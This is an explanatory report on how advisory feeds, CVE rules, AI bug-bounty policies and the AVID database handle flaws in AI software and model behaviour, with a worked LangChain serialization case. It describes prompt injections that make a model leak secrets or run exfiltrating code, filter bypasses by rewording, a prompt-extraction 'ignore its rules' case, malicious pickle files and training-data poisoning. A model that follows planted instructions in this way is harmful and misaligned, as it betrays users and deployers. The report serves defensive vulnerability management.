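# AI vulnerability advisory feeds and the triage of automatically opened tickets

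## How a reported flaw becomes a ticket

An advisory is a published notice of a flaw in a piece of software. It lists the software, the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw, if there is one. There are too many advisories for anyone to read them all. The US standards agency NIST added details to nearly 42,000 vulnerability records in 2025 and still could not keep up (NIST, 2026). Companies therefore use a program to compare advisories with a list of the software they have installed. The program gets the advisories from a feed, which is any source that software can download or query. When an advisory matches something on the list, the program opens a ticket, which is a tracked task with an owner and a state such as "open" or "closed".

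The software used to build and run AI also has security flaws, and advisories about them are distributed in the same way as those for other software. Four sources recur in this report. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, lists publicly disclosed flaws in all kinds of software and adds details such as severity scores. Since April 2026, it has added these details only to records that meet its priority criteria. OSV collects advisories about open-source software and organises them by package name and version. Huntr paid researchers who reported flaws in open-source AI software until it closed that programme to new reports on 30 June 2026. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, also covers harmful behaviour by AI models, which NVD and OSV mostly leave out.

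This section follows a real flaw, with its actual dates and records, to a ticket at an invented company called Pellworth. Pellworth sells home insurance, and its website has a chatbot that answers questions about claims. Its developers built the chatbot with LangChain, an open-source framework that connects language models to documents, databases and other programs. The flaw was a critical one in langchain-core, the framework's central package, and LangChain's maintainers fixed it in December 2025.

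### From discovery to a published record

A researcher at the security company Cyata found the flaw by reading code. LangChain often converts complex objects to text (serialization) and rebuilds them later (deserialization). It marks its own objects with the key "lc" so that it can recognise them when it rebuilds them. Two functions that write the text, dumps() and dumpd(), did not check whether ordinary data contained the same key. An attacker who put "lc" into that data could make LangChain rebuild it as one of LangChain's own objects, and one kind of object fetches a secret, such as a password, from the server's settings. According to Cyata (2025), the bug had existed for two and a half years, and it was missing code, which is harder to notice than bad code.

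The researcher sent a report through huntr on 4 December 2025, and the maintainers acknowledged it the next day. A report like this describes which functions are faulty, how to trigger the fault and what an attacker gains, so that the maintainers can check the claim. It stays private while they do this and write a fix. During that time, Pellworth's tools have no information about the flaw and, with luck, attackers don't know about it.

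Once the maintainers have confirmed a flaw, it needs a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the ID lets several parties discuss a vulnerability and know that they mean the same one. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign the ID, and each CNA has a stated scope, often its own products. GitHub, which hosts LangChain's code, was the CNA in this case and reserved CVE-2025-68664 late on 22 December.

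If a project has no CNA of its own, its supplier can send a CVE request to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the CVE list. The person who found the flaw can send the request instead if the supplier refuses to or does not answer. MITRE asks for at least the type of problem, the vendor or project, the product, the version, a description and a link to a public reference, which together are most of the information a later reader will have.

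GitHub published its own advisory, GHSA-c67j-w6g6-q2cm in the GitHub Advisory Database, at 18:46 UTC on 23 December, and the CVE record four hours later. The record, the CVE Program's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), is a short structured entry that programs can read. It contains a description, links to the fix, and two standard labels. The first is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of error that cause vulnerabilities. The second is a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

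A formula calculates a CVSS score from the answers to a fixed set of questions about the flaw. These include whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a mistake by a user, and how much confidential data could leak. GitHub answered that the attack works over a network, needs no account or help from a user, and can expose a great deal of confidential data.

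Other organisations then add to the record, which is called enrichment. Sixteen hours after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that a demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it. NVD had its copy within half an hour of publication, but NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* dates NIST's first analysis to 13 January 2026, three weeks later. NIST also rated the flaw less severe than GitHub did. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68664* (2025), a copy of the NVD entry in another public database, lists both scores, 9.3 (critical) from GitHub and 8.2 (high) from NVD. They differ only because GitHub judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and NIST judged that it could not. If Pellworth's rules allow two days for a critical flaw and two weeks for a high one, this disagreement moves the deadline by twelve days.

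### From the record to a ticket

The public record doesn't mention Pellworth. To connect it to a private system, a tool needs an inventory of that system, usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Pellworth's developers may never have typed the name langchain-core, because it was installed as a dependency of other LangChain packages. The chatbot's SBOM still lists it, at version 1.2.3.

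The tool now has to recognise langchain-core in the advisory, which is hard because the databases use different naming systems. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem*, trace much of the disagreement between scanning tools to this step and find no consistently unambiguous mapping between the naming systems. NVD uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which builds a name from vendor, product and version. GitHub and OSV use the name developers use to download the package, plus its ecosystem, which for langchain-core is PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A package URL, or purl, combines the ecosystem, name and version in one string. OSV's *ECHO-fb5a-79b4-ed97* (2026), another company's advisory about the same flaw, includes the purl without a version.

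| Where the name appears | Name of the LangChain component |
|---|---|
| CVE record | vendor `langchain-ai`, product `langchain` |
| NVD's first analysis (CPE) | `cpe:2.3:a:langchain:langchain:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*` |
| NVD's later version (CPE) | `cpe:2.3:a:langchain:langchain_core:*:*:*:*:*:python:*:*` |
| GitHub's advisory | ecosystem `PyPI`, package `langchain-core` |
| Package URL | `pkg:pypi/langchain-core` |
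| Pellworth's SBOM | `pkg:pypi/langchain-core@1.2.3` |

A person can easily tell that these names belong together, but a program that compares strings can't match them. The first two rows pose a further problem because "langchain" is also the name of a separate package with its own version numbers. Pellworth's tool reads GitHub's advisories, so the names match and it can compare versions. GitHub's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) reproduces, gives two affected ranges: versions before 0.3.81, and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. Version 1.2.3 falls in the second range, so the tool records a finding, a statement that this installed component matches this advisory.

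That happens overnight on 23 December. A tool that waited for NVD's CPE name would have had nothing to compare until 13 January, and would then have had the wrong package's name until NIST changed the entry.

The finding becomes a ticket when somebody has to act on it. Pellworth's ticket contains the component, the installed version, the first fixed version (1.2.5), the severity and a link to the advisory. The tool assigns it to the chatbot team. If the chatbot runs on three servers, the tool may record three findings but open only one ticket. It should also open only one ticket when the CVE record arrives through a different feed, because GitHub's advisory lists CVE-2025-68664 as an alias, another identifier for the same flaw.

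### Two decisions called triage

Security people use the word triage for two jobs, which different people do at different times with different evidence.

Maintainers and CNAs triage reports by asking whether the researcher's claim describes a real vulnerability in anyone's installation. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. A bug with no effect on security should not count. A CNA should assign an ID when it has reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope. If the supplier has already decided that the flaw is real, the CNA should normally agree. This work takes time, and much of it falls on maintainers, who are often volunteers. Huntr cites relieving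 that burden as a major reason for ending its open-source programme.

A company that uses the software triages findings for its own systems. Pellworth's chatbot team accepts that the flaw exists and checks Pellworth's code and servers to decide whether it matters there, and how soon. The advisory lists twelve ways of using LangChain that expose an application. One of them is calling version "v1" of astream_events, a function that passes along a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. Applications that call "v2" are not vulnerable by that route.

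Suppose the team finds "v1". The ticket then goes to the top of the list because anyone on the internet can use the chatbot, and the server's settings contain the key to the model provider's service and the password to the claims database.

Finding "v2" would probably not have been enough reason for the team to mark the ticket "not affected". Cyata warns that a quick look at the code is unlikely to catch every route through such a complex framework. Cyata sells products that help companies find such exposures, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but it is probably right here. Several of the twelve routes run through LangChain's internals, where Pellworth's developers would have no reason to look. According to the advisory that GCVE reproduces, most users can upgrade without changing their code, although some stricter defaults may break unusual applications. Because the fix is this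 easy, it makes sense to upgrade first and study the code afterwards. Studying the code first can make more sense when an upgrade would take weeks of rewriting, since a careful finding of "not affected" can then save a great deal of work.

The two jobs can correctly produce opposite answers, because a flaw can be real and critical in general but harmless at a company that never runs the vulnerable code. If Pellworth misjudges its ticket, the mistake harms Pellworth, but if a CNA publishes a record for a nonexistent flaw or lists the wrong versions, every company that uses the package can get a pointless ticket, or no ticket when it needs one.

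Pellworth's team upgrades to 1.2.5 on Christmas Eve. It also replaces both secrets, since they could already have been stolen before the upgrade. The next scan detects version 1.2.5, which is outside the affected ranges, so the finding disappears and the ticket closes.

The ticket closes for one advisory only. In May 2026 GitHub reviewed another advisory about langchain-core, and OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) lists versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.3.3, the first fixed version, as affected. Version 1.2.5, which fixed the first flaw in December, now counts as vulnerable. GitLab, which publishes advisories alongside its own scanning tool, describes part of the new problem as another way to bypass the escaping of data between dumps() and loads(), close to the first flaw. If Pellworth has not upgraded since Christmas, its tool makes a new finding and opens a new ticket.

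### Flaws that an upgrade does not remove

The December flaw is an AI software vulnerability, meaning an ordinary security flaw in a library, server or application that people use to build or run AI. An AI model can still play a part in the attack, and according to the advisory, the most common route is the model's own output. Using a technique security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the chatbot will read, perhaps a document attached to a claim. The model follows them and writes an "lc" key into its reply, and langchain-core later wrongly treats that part of the reply as one of its own objects.

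Two things went wrong in that attack, and the upgrade fixed one of them. Version 1.2.5 no longer wrongly treats the reply as an object, but the model is unchanged. It may still follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a document, such as an instruction to promise a customer a payment that the policy does not cover. This is a model behaviour flaw, an unwanted behaviour of the model itself. Bias is another such flaw. For example, the chatbot might give shorter and less helpful answers to customers who write in poor English.

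The presence of AI does not determine which kind a flaw is. The CVE Program forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign an ID based solely on the type of technology, and it names artificial intelligence as an example. In practice, the two kinds differ in how they are repaired. The langchain-core flaw has a package name, a range of vulnerable versions and a fixed version, all of which a program can compare with an SBOM. A flaw that makes a chatbot obey planted instructions may have none of these. The model may run on the provider's servers and never appear in Pellworth's SBOM. Its behaviour may also depend on how Pellworth worded its own instructions, so the same model may misbehave at one company and not at another. Pellworth can switch models, filter what customers upload or limit what the chatbot may do, but it then has to test the chatbot to learn whether the change worked.

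A ticket for a behavioural flaw usually starts with a person, such as a tester or a customer who complains. A person also has to decide when to close it, because no one can tell from a version number that the behaviour has gone.

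## Which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities and where they are reported

Pellworth's scanner can open a ticket only if someone has published a record of the flaw, and for most software that record has a CVE ID. An AI flaw gets an ID if a CNA accepts it as a vulnerability. Researchers can report other flaws to AI companies or public databases, but few of them publish records that a scanner can match with installed software.

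### The rules for a CVE ID

The CVE Program's current rules for CNAs took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability as either the exploitable weakness already described or a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The second part of the definition matters more for AI because it can cover a model's behaviour. But the policy has to concern security, which rules out most complaints about what chatbots say.

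Under the rules, an effect on security could be that an attacker gains access or that a service becomes unavailable. The CNA should assign an ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act on it or assess the risk, even when no fix exists. A CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign the ID, so that people have a name for the issue while they debate it.

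A 2024 revision introduced the ban on deciding by type of technology alone. According to the CVE Program's (2024) notes from a workshop that October, presenters summed up the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The program's new AI Working Group was more cautious at the same event, where its members were still asking what it means for a model to have a vulnerability. They said that a poor answer from a language model does not get an ID, but that a model which violates a security policy might. They also saw a practical difficulty because model providers rarely specify what their models will not generate.

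The group then surveyed its members on when they would assign an ID, with "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). By October 2025 it had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month record the group's view that most problems come from the software built around a model, not the model itself. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. As of early December 2026 the program does not appear to have published it in either form, so CNAs still have to work from the general rules.

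The supplier's own CNA usually decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE ID. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and the CVE Program has a pilot for frontier AI companies in that role. OpenAI's (2025) policy excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign IDs to flaws on its own servers. Microsoft, by contrast, began publishing CVE records in June 2024 for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers didn't need to take any action.

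If a flaw is already public and the supplier's CNA has declined to assign an ID, or has announced in advance that it will decline, a Root, which is an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must direct another CNA to assign the ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a dispute in which a supplier's CNA did not at first regard an issue as a vulnerability, but a second CNA did and eventually published the record. Such disputes can take much longer than the 72 hours that people associate with the program because, as Board members explained, the time allowed for assigning an ID starts only once somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists.

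### Three cases

Loading a model file can be unsafe because many model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Python carries out those instructions when a program loads the file, so an attacker who gets a developer to load a doctored model can run code on the developer's computer. The harm to security is obvious, and the vulnerability record can name a product, the framework that loaded the file without restrictions. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by NVIDIA's security staff, also argues that the framework should get the CVE ID, since switching to a safe file format removes the risk without changing the model.

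The CNA should treat running such instructions as a vulnerability if the framework does so by default and users would not expect it, but not if a user has turned on an option that the documentation clearly describes as unsafe. Tools that share the same vulnerable code share one ID, but tools that each misuse pickle in their own code, when a safe way of using it exists, get separate IDs. A company that runs several tools with separate IDs may therefore get several tickets for what looks like the same mistake, and it needs them all because each tool has its own fix.

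CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a file that an attacker built from scratch to infect people's computers gets no CVE ID. But they may assign one to a legitimate product that somebody has tampered with, which could include a popular model.

The second case is prompt injection that leads to code execution. Suppose Pellworth's analysts use an open-source tool that answers questions about claims by running Python code that a model writes. An attacker hides instructions in a claim document. The model follows them and writes code that sends the claims database to the attacker, and the tool runs it. This also passes the tests, and the record would again list the application. Its developers can run the code in an isolated environment without network access, which doesn't require changing the model.

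Suppose instead that the tool has a filter to detect planted instructions, and a researcher gets past it by rewording them. Under the rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its code contains a specific flaw. According to *No CVE No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, the working group made a similar distinction in its early conclusions between prompt injections that only evade detection, which generally get no ID, and those that produce a classic security weakness such as exposed personal data.

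CNAs have already assigned IDs to flaws on the second side of that line. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows a record for a flaw in GitLab's code-hosting software that could let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The record gives three ranges of affected versions, the earliest from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. A scanner can match against these ranges as it did for langchain-core.

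The flaw's weakness class, CWE-1427, covers software that builds a model's instructions from text an outsider can control. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* explains that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

CVE-2026-126767, which also appears in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, is a more doubtful case. An attacker could tell the assistant in the product REMS to ignore its rules and reveal its internal instructions. The direct harm is small, since the instructions mainly help an attacker write better prompt injections. The security company VulnCheck, acting as CNA, assigned an ID. Another CNA could reasonably have refused, but the preference for assigning IDs in unclear cases supports VulnCheck's choice.

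The third case is biased output, such as when Pellworth's chatbot gives worse replies to customers who write in poor English. No attacker gains access, no data leaks and the service stays up. The bias may break the law or a Pellworth policy on treating customers, but it doesn't violate a security policy, so a CNA should not assign a CVE ID.

The answer could change if somebody had planted examples in the training data so that a particular phrase made the model reject valid claims, because an attacker would then have damaged the integrity of the product. NVIDIA treats such deliberate poisoning as the one case in which a model itself might deserve an ID, because people can identify the specific compromised file and stop using it. It adds that checking where a model came from will often deal with the problem better.

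### AI flaws in the CVE list

The rules favour flaws in frameworks and applications, and so do CVE records. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), a paper for the AISec workshop, classified about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 using a set of AI agents, in which one proposes a label and another criticises it. The agents put each record into one of three classes: flaws unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the AI supply chain (the software used to build AI systems), and adversarial AI (attacks on the AI itself). They then sorted the adversarial records by NIST's 2025 classification of such attacks.

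About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two thirds of these were ordinary software flaws in the supply chain (about 1,340, or 1.05% of all records), and the rest were adversarial flaws (about 670, or 0.52%). Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's categories still had few records.

The smaller figure is sensitive to labelling errors. If the agents wrongly labelled one in 500 of the unrelated records as adversarial, those errors would account for about 250 of the 670. CVE descriptions are often short, and Maugeri recommends giving future classifiers the full advisories. The low share also doesn't establish that models rarely misbehave, because CNAs reject most reports of such behaviour before they reach the list.

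### What AI companies accept

A researcher who finds a flaw in a commercial product normally reports it to its maker. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked whether 264 AI companies had a way to receive such reports. They took the companies from product lists by the market analyst Gartner and searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and security.txt, a standard file that lists a website's security contact. They found no public channel at 36% of the companies. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted them without payment, and the rest gave little more than a contact address.

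Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI security in their policies. Model providers did best, with 48% mentioning it and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, which is worrying for a company like Pellworth if its developers depend on one of them.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often these policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of flaw:

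| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the companies applied much the same standard as the CVE rules. They accepted flaws with familiar security consequences and often rejected flaws in a model's output. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Amazon saw no clear effect of hallucinations on application security. The companies in the table often accepted model extraction, probably because the theft of a model is very expensive for the company that made it.

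A company whose policy does not mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues put 115 companies in a "silent" group, whose policies neither invite nor reject such reports. A researcher who can show that a prompt injection leaks customers' data might have no trouble getting these companies to accept the report, but one who has found a jailbreak would have to guess whether they would.

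### Other places to report

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, four of which belong to AI companies. They distinguish an incident, which has already caused harm, from a hazard or vulnerability, which may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the term "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability".

| Reporting system | Reports it accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
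|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI reward programme | vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's content form | safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| CERT/CC | vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
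| MITRE ATLAS | all incidents | 15 | 53 |
| AVID | vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | all three kinds | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | all three kinds | 9 | 10 |
| OECD | all three kinds | 7 | 29 |

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is the natural place to report a vulnerability that affects several suppliers, because it can bring them together before anyone publishes the details. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its reporting form has 53 fields, so it suits an organisation that has investigated an attack better than a customer who only suspects one.

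The AI Incident Database collects reports from journalists, users and researchers of cases in which AI has caused harm, and people review each entry. If Pellworth's chatbot had wrongly talked a customer out of a valid claim, that case would belong there. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, also accepts reports of flaws in other companies' models, so a researcher can try it when a model's developer isn't interested in a report. AVID covers harmful behaviour too, but it has paused new vulnerability entries.

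Even specialists find it hard to choose among these channels. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. The forms also omit details that developers need to reproduce a flaw. Most ask only for the model's name, not its version or whether the reporter reached it through a website, a programming interface or someone else's product. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the flaw is already public, which those who receive reports consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

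FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, puts a single form in front of the others. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form shows guidance on the proper authorities and stops the normal submission, because possessing such evidence can itself be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

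The form produces a report in JSON-LD, a structured format that programs can interpret. If the reporter tags a particular model, FLARE-AI adds its developer and the relevant databases and coordinators to a list of recipients. The reporter chooses who gets the report, or can download it without sending it. Longpre and colleagues designed the format to work with CVE, CWE and AVID, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way. Longpre's team tested prototypes with security researchers, who filed flaws they had found earlier, but has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

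A common format would save Pellworth's developers some typing if they reported a flaw, but it would help the scanner less. Although a FLARE-AI report can name a model and its version, Pellworth's SBOM may not list the model, and a provider can change a model on its own servers without Pellworth installing anything.

### Vulnerabilities or flaws

Some security specialists think AI flaws need no special category. A command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database query or a language model, they argue, and existing rules can handle both. NVIDIA makes a narrower version of this argument. It compares an AI model to a database that answers every query correctly, including an attacker's, so the fault lies with the application that let the attacker send the query. NVIDIA would consider giving a model a vulnerability ID only if the model had failed at its intended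 function in a way that breaches security, and if the ID would help users find and repair that particular model. It thinks models almost never meet either condition, because attacks such as jailbreaks work on models in general.

NVIDIA writes that CVEs exist for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", which is stricter than the CVE rules. Under those rules, a CNA should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. The flaw also doesn't have to be specific to one product. If a function or specification can't be used securely, all products that use it share a single ID.

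In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) call for a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, with its own IDs, weakness classes and severity scores. They argue that CVSS misses harms such as worse decisions, and that a fixed score soon goes out of date when a model keeps learning. They would also extend the SBOM to list models and their training data, which a scanner could then match against known vulnerabilities.

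Fazelnia and colleagues' worked example is membership inference, in which an attacker studies a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They give it an ID and a severity of 9.0 out of 10, whereas NVIDIA concludes that a model subject to the same attack is behaving as expected. The remedies partly support NVIDIA's view, because the service can apply two of the three, returning fewer details and rounding the numbers, without changing the model. The third, adding noise to the data or parameters during training, changes the model itself.

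Longpre and colleagues prefer "flaw" as the broad term. Their definition closely follows the second half of the CVE Program's, except that the violated policy may concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. The biased chatbot therefore qualifies, and so does a jailbreak. NVIDIA considers an ID pointless because one attack can work on many models. Longpre and colleagues see the same fact as a reason to share the report, because a developer who receives it has little incentive to warn competitors.

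Public records of harm give the broader category some support. Piao and colleagues matched 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database to AI companies and found that most concerned content safety, while the companies' policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Some of that gap may come from how incidents reach the database, since journalists notice a chatbot's offensive reply more easily than a quiet theft of data. Even so, a company that watched only CVE records would miss many of the ways its chatbot could hurt customers.

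For automatically opened tickets, the narrower definition still works better. A CVE record for "this model can be jailbroken" would match every company that uses the model, every day, and no upgrade would close the tickets. Staff who see enough of these tickets stop reading the others. The broader reports are more useful to the people who choose a model, test it and decide what it may do, if someone at Pellworth is assigned to read them.

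## AVID: how its records are built and filled

AVID publishes many of the broader records that the CVE Program leaves out. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* counts unintentional failures as vulnerabilities, including demographic bias in a model and high sensitivity to small changes in its input. By that definition, the bias in Pellworth's chatbot is a vulnerability, even though nobody has attacked the chatbot.

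The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs AVID. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, co-founder Subho Majumdar announced a first release with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. According to AVID's *Introduction*, the database is meant to extend NVD and to connect it with the attacks in MITRE ATLAS and the harms in the AI Incident Database. AVID also tries to identify the model and dataset behind each failure in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

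### Vulnerabilities and reports

AVID has two classes of record. A report describes one occurrence of a failure and gives the evidence for it. A vulnerability describes a failure that recurs, and can link to several reports. The letter in the identifier shows the class, so AVID-2022-V001 is a vulnerability and AVID-2022-R0003 is a report. The year in the identifier can differ from the year of the flaw, and many records numbered 2026 concern flaws from 2024 or earlier.

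AVID-2022-V001 concerns gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a Google language model that fills in missing words. The entry, published in December 2022, links to two reports (AVID, 2022). AVID-2022-R0001 covers a test with HONEST, a metric for how often a model completes sentences about men and women with hurtful words. AVID-2022-R0003 covers a test with the Winobias dataset, in which the model filled in pronouns in sentences about people with various professions. AVID (2022) describes the result as significant bias.

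Either test could mislead on its own, because HONEST depends on a list of hurtful words and Winobias covers only professions. Together they are better evidence that the bias is in the model and not in one test. The vulnerability entry credits Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model, so a test by someone else would still be useful.

AVID's documentation uses the same entry as its example but mistakenly lists AVID-2022-R0002 as the second report. R0002 tests a different model, xlm-roberta-base, which has its own vulnerability entry.

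### The fields of a record

Giskard, a company that makes testing tools for AI, shows in a tutorial how a test result becomes an AVID report. The example is a chatbot built with LangChain and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answers questions about a UN climate report. Giskard's tool sends the chatbot pairs of questions, one neutral and one with a false premise. The chatbot described extinctions when asked how climate change would affect biodiversity, but when asked why the report suggests that climate change will increase biodiversity, it accepted the premise and tried to explain it.

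Three pairs of answers contradicted each other, and the tool put them into a report with these fields:

| Field | Content in Giskard's example |
|---|---|
| Affected artifact | a model called "Climate Change Question Answering"; developer and deployer left empty |
| Problem type | class "LLM Evaluation", type "Detection", and a description of the contradictory answers |
| Metrics | "Failing samples", with a value of 3, the detection method and the full text of the answers |
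| References | a link to Giskard |
| Taxonomy tags | Ethics; Generative Misinformation; Evaluation |
| Credit | empty |
| Date reported | 12 December 2023 |

The scan took about three minutes and cost 39 cents in calls to GPT-4, which judged the answers. A person then has to fill in missing details, such as the chatbot's developer and the company that deployed it. The artifact's name is whatever the tester called the project, so there is no reason to expect another company's scanner to match it.

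Vulnerability entries have much the same structure as reports. They also include a list of linked reports and the dates of publication and last change, whereas a report has only the date reported. AVID's Python toolkit, avidtools, can turn a report into a new vulnerability entry. However, the version documented in AVID's *Datamodels* can't add a report to an existing entry, so somebody has to add a second measurement by hand.

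### Four types of report

AVID's *Base Classes* divides reports into four types, in increasing order of quantitative evidence:

| Type | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | a qualitative evaluation of one sample or a handful | ChatGPT links the wrong authors to papers |
| Advisory | a qualitative evaluation of several incidents | ChatGPT fails to follow rules about which words to use |
| Measurement | a quantitative evaluation with data and a metric | GPT-4o mini's result on a benchmark of harmful tasks |
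| Detection | a measurement that crosses a threshold or fails a statistical test | bert-base-uncased's bias on Winobias |

"Advisory" therefore has a narrower meaning in AVID than elsewhere. AVID doesn't apply its definition strictly, however, because it also assigns this type to records imported from the CVE list, most of which describe a single software flaw and don't evaluate several incidents.

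A Detection can also rest on a single failing answer, as in the second report of this type from Giskard's scan. The test question was whether climate change makes unicorns go extinct, and the chatbot replied that there was no evidence of this, without mentioning that unicorns don't exist. The tool's threshold was low enough for that one answer to trigger a report. A company that wants to open tickets only for well-supported problems should therefore check the number of samples as well as the type.

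### The taxonomy

AVID classifies each failure in two ways. One is the effect view, meant for auditors, who want to know what harm a system could do. It has three domains: Security, Ethics and Performance. Each domain contains categories and subcategories with their own codes. The bert-base-uncased entry has the code E0101, for group fairness, under Ethics. The unicorn answer has P0204, for accuracy, under Performance.

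The lifecycle view shows developers which stage of a project the failure belongs to. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* lists six stages from a standard data-mining process: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. The bias in bert-base-uncased belongs to the evaluation stage.

These tags are more useful for model behaviour than for ordinary software flaws. AVID's imported records for GitLab, the annotation tool CVAT and the data platform MLDB.ai all have the same two codes, S0100 for "Software Vulnerability" and L06 for "Deployment". But the GitLab flaw lets an attacker run code by importing a doctored project, while the CVAT flaw requires tricking a logged-in user into opening a malicious link. The CVAT record also has a CWE label, which identifies the error much more precisely.

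Until 2026, AVID mapped all its records to its own taxonomy. It has since created a Taxonomy Library, which includes that taxonomy, CVSS scores and the attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS. AVID shares the taxonomies in the format of MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging information about security threats. Other organisations can write their own classifications in this format and apply them to AVID's records. Pellworth, for example, could have a category for failures that affect claims payments, but someone there would have to decide which records belong in it.

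### The 2026 rebuild

AVID grew slowly for its first three years. AVID's *Database* lists eight reports numbered 2022 or 2023, none numbered 2024, and 25 numbered 2025, 23 of which are benchmark results. It also lists 39 vulnerability entries, all numbered 2022 or 2023. These cover a wide range of algorithmic systems and include a security robot's fall into a fountain and the aircraft crashes involving MCAS, Boeing's automatic flight-control software.

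Around March 2026, AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, which comprises generative models that anyone can download, closed services such as ChatGPT, tools for developers, and finished applications and agents. AVID kept its older records, with a note that they date from the broader scope. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the scope changed because many serious failures now occur in the system around a model. One new record, for instance, covers a prompt injection that leads to code execution in GPT Academic, an open-source research assistant.

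The release added 277 reports. Some cover CVE records, either for AI software, which AVID found in a digest by Mileva, or for the AI agent OpenClaw. Others contain test results from the open-source tools garak and Inspect, or jailbreaks from Mozilla's 0DIN programme. The security companies Wiz and Mindgard and the browser maker The Browser Company reported a smaller number of failures.

AVID added no new vulnerability entries in this release and is keeping all new submissions as reports for now. Majumdar says this is because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and AVID wants to work with other organisations on a definition. NVIDIA's view of what counts as one, for example, is very different from that of Longpre and colleagues.

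But vulnerability entries connect reports of the same failure, so the pause leaves related reports unconnected. For example, AVID has separate 2026 reports on how several models respond to instructions hidden in documents. A vulnerability entry could have gathered them, as AVID-2022-V001 did for the two tests of bert-base-uncased. Without one, Pellworth's staff would have to find and compare the reports themselves.

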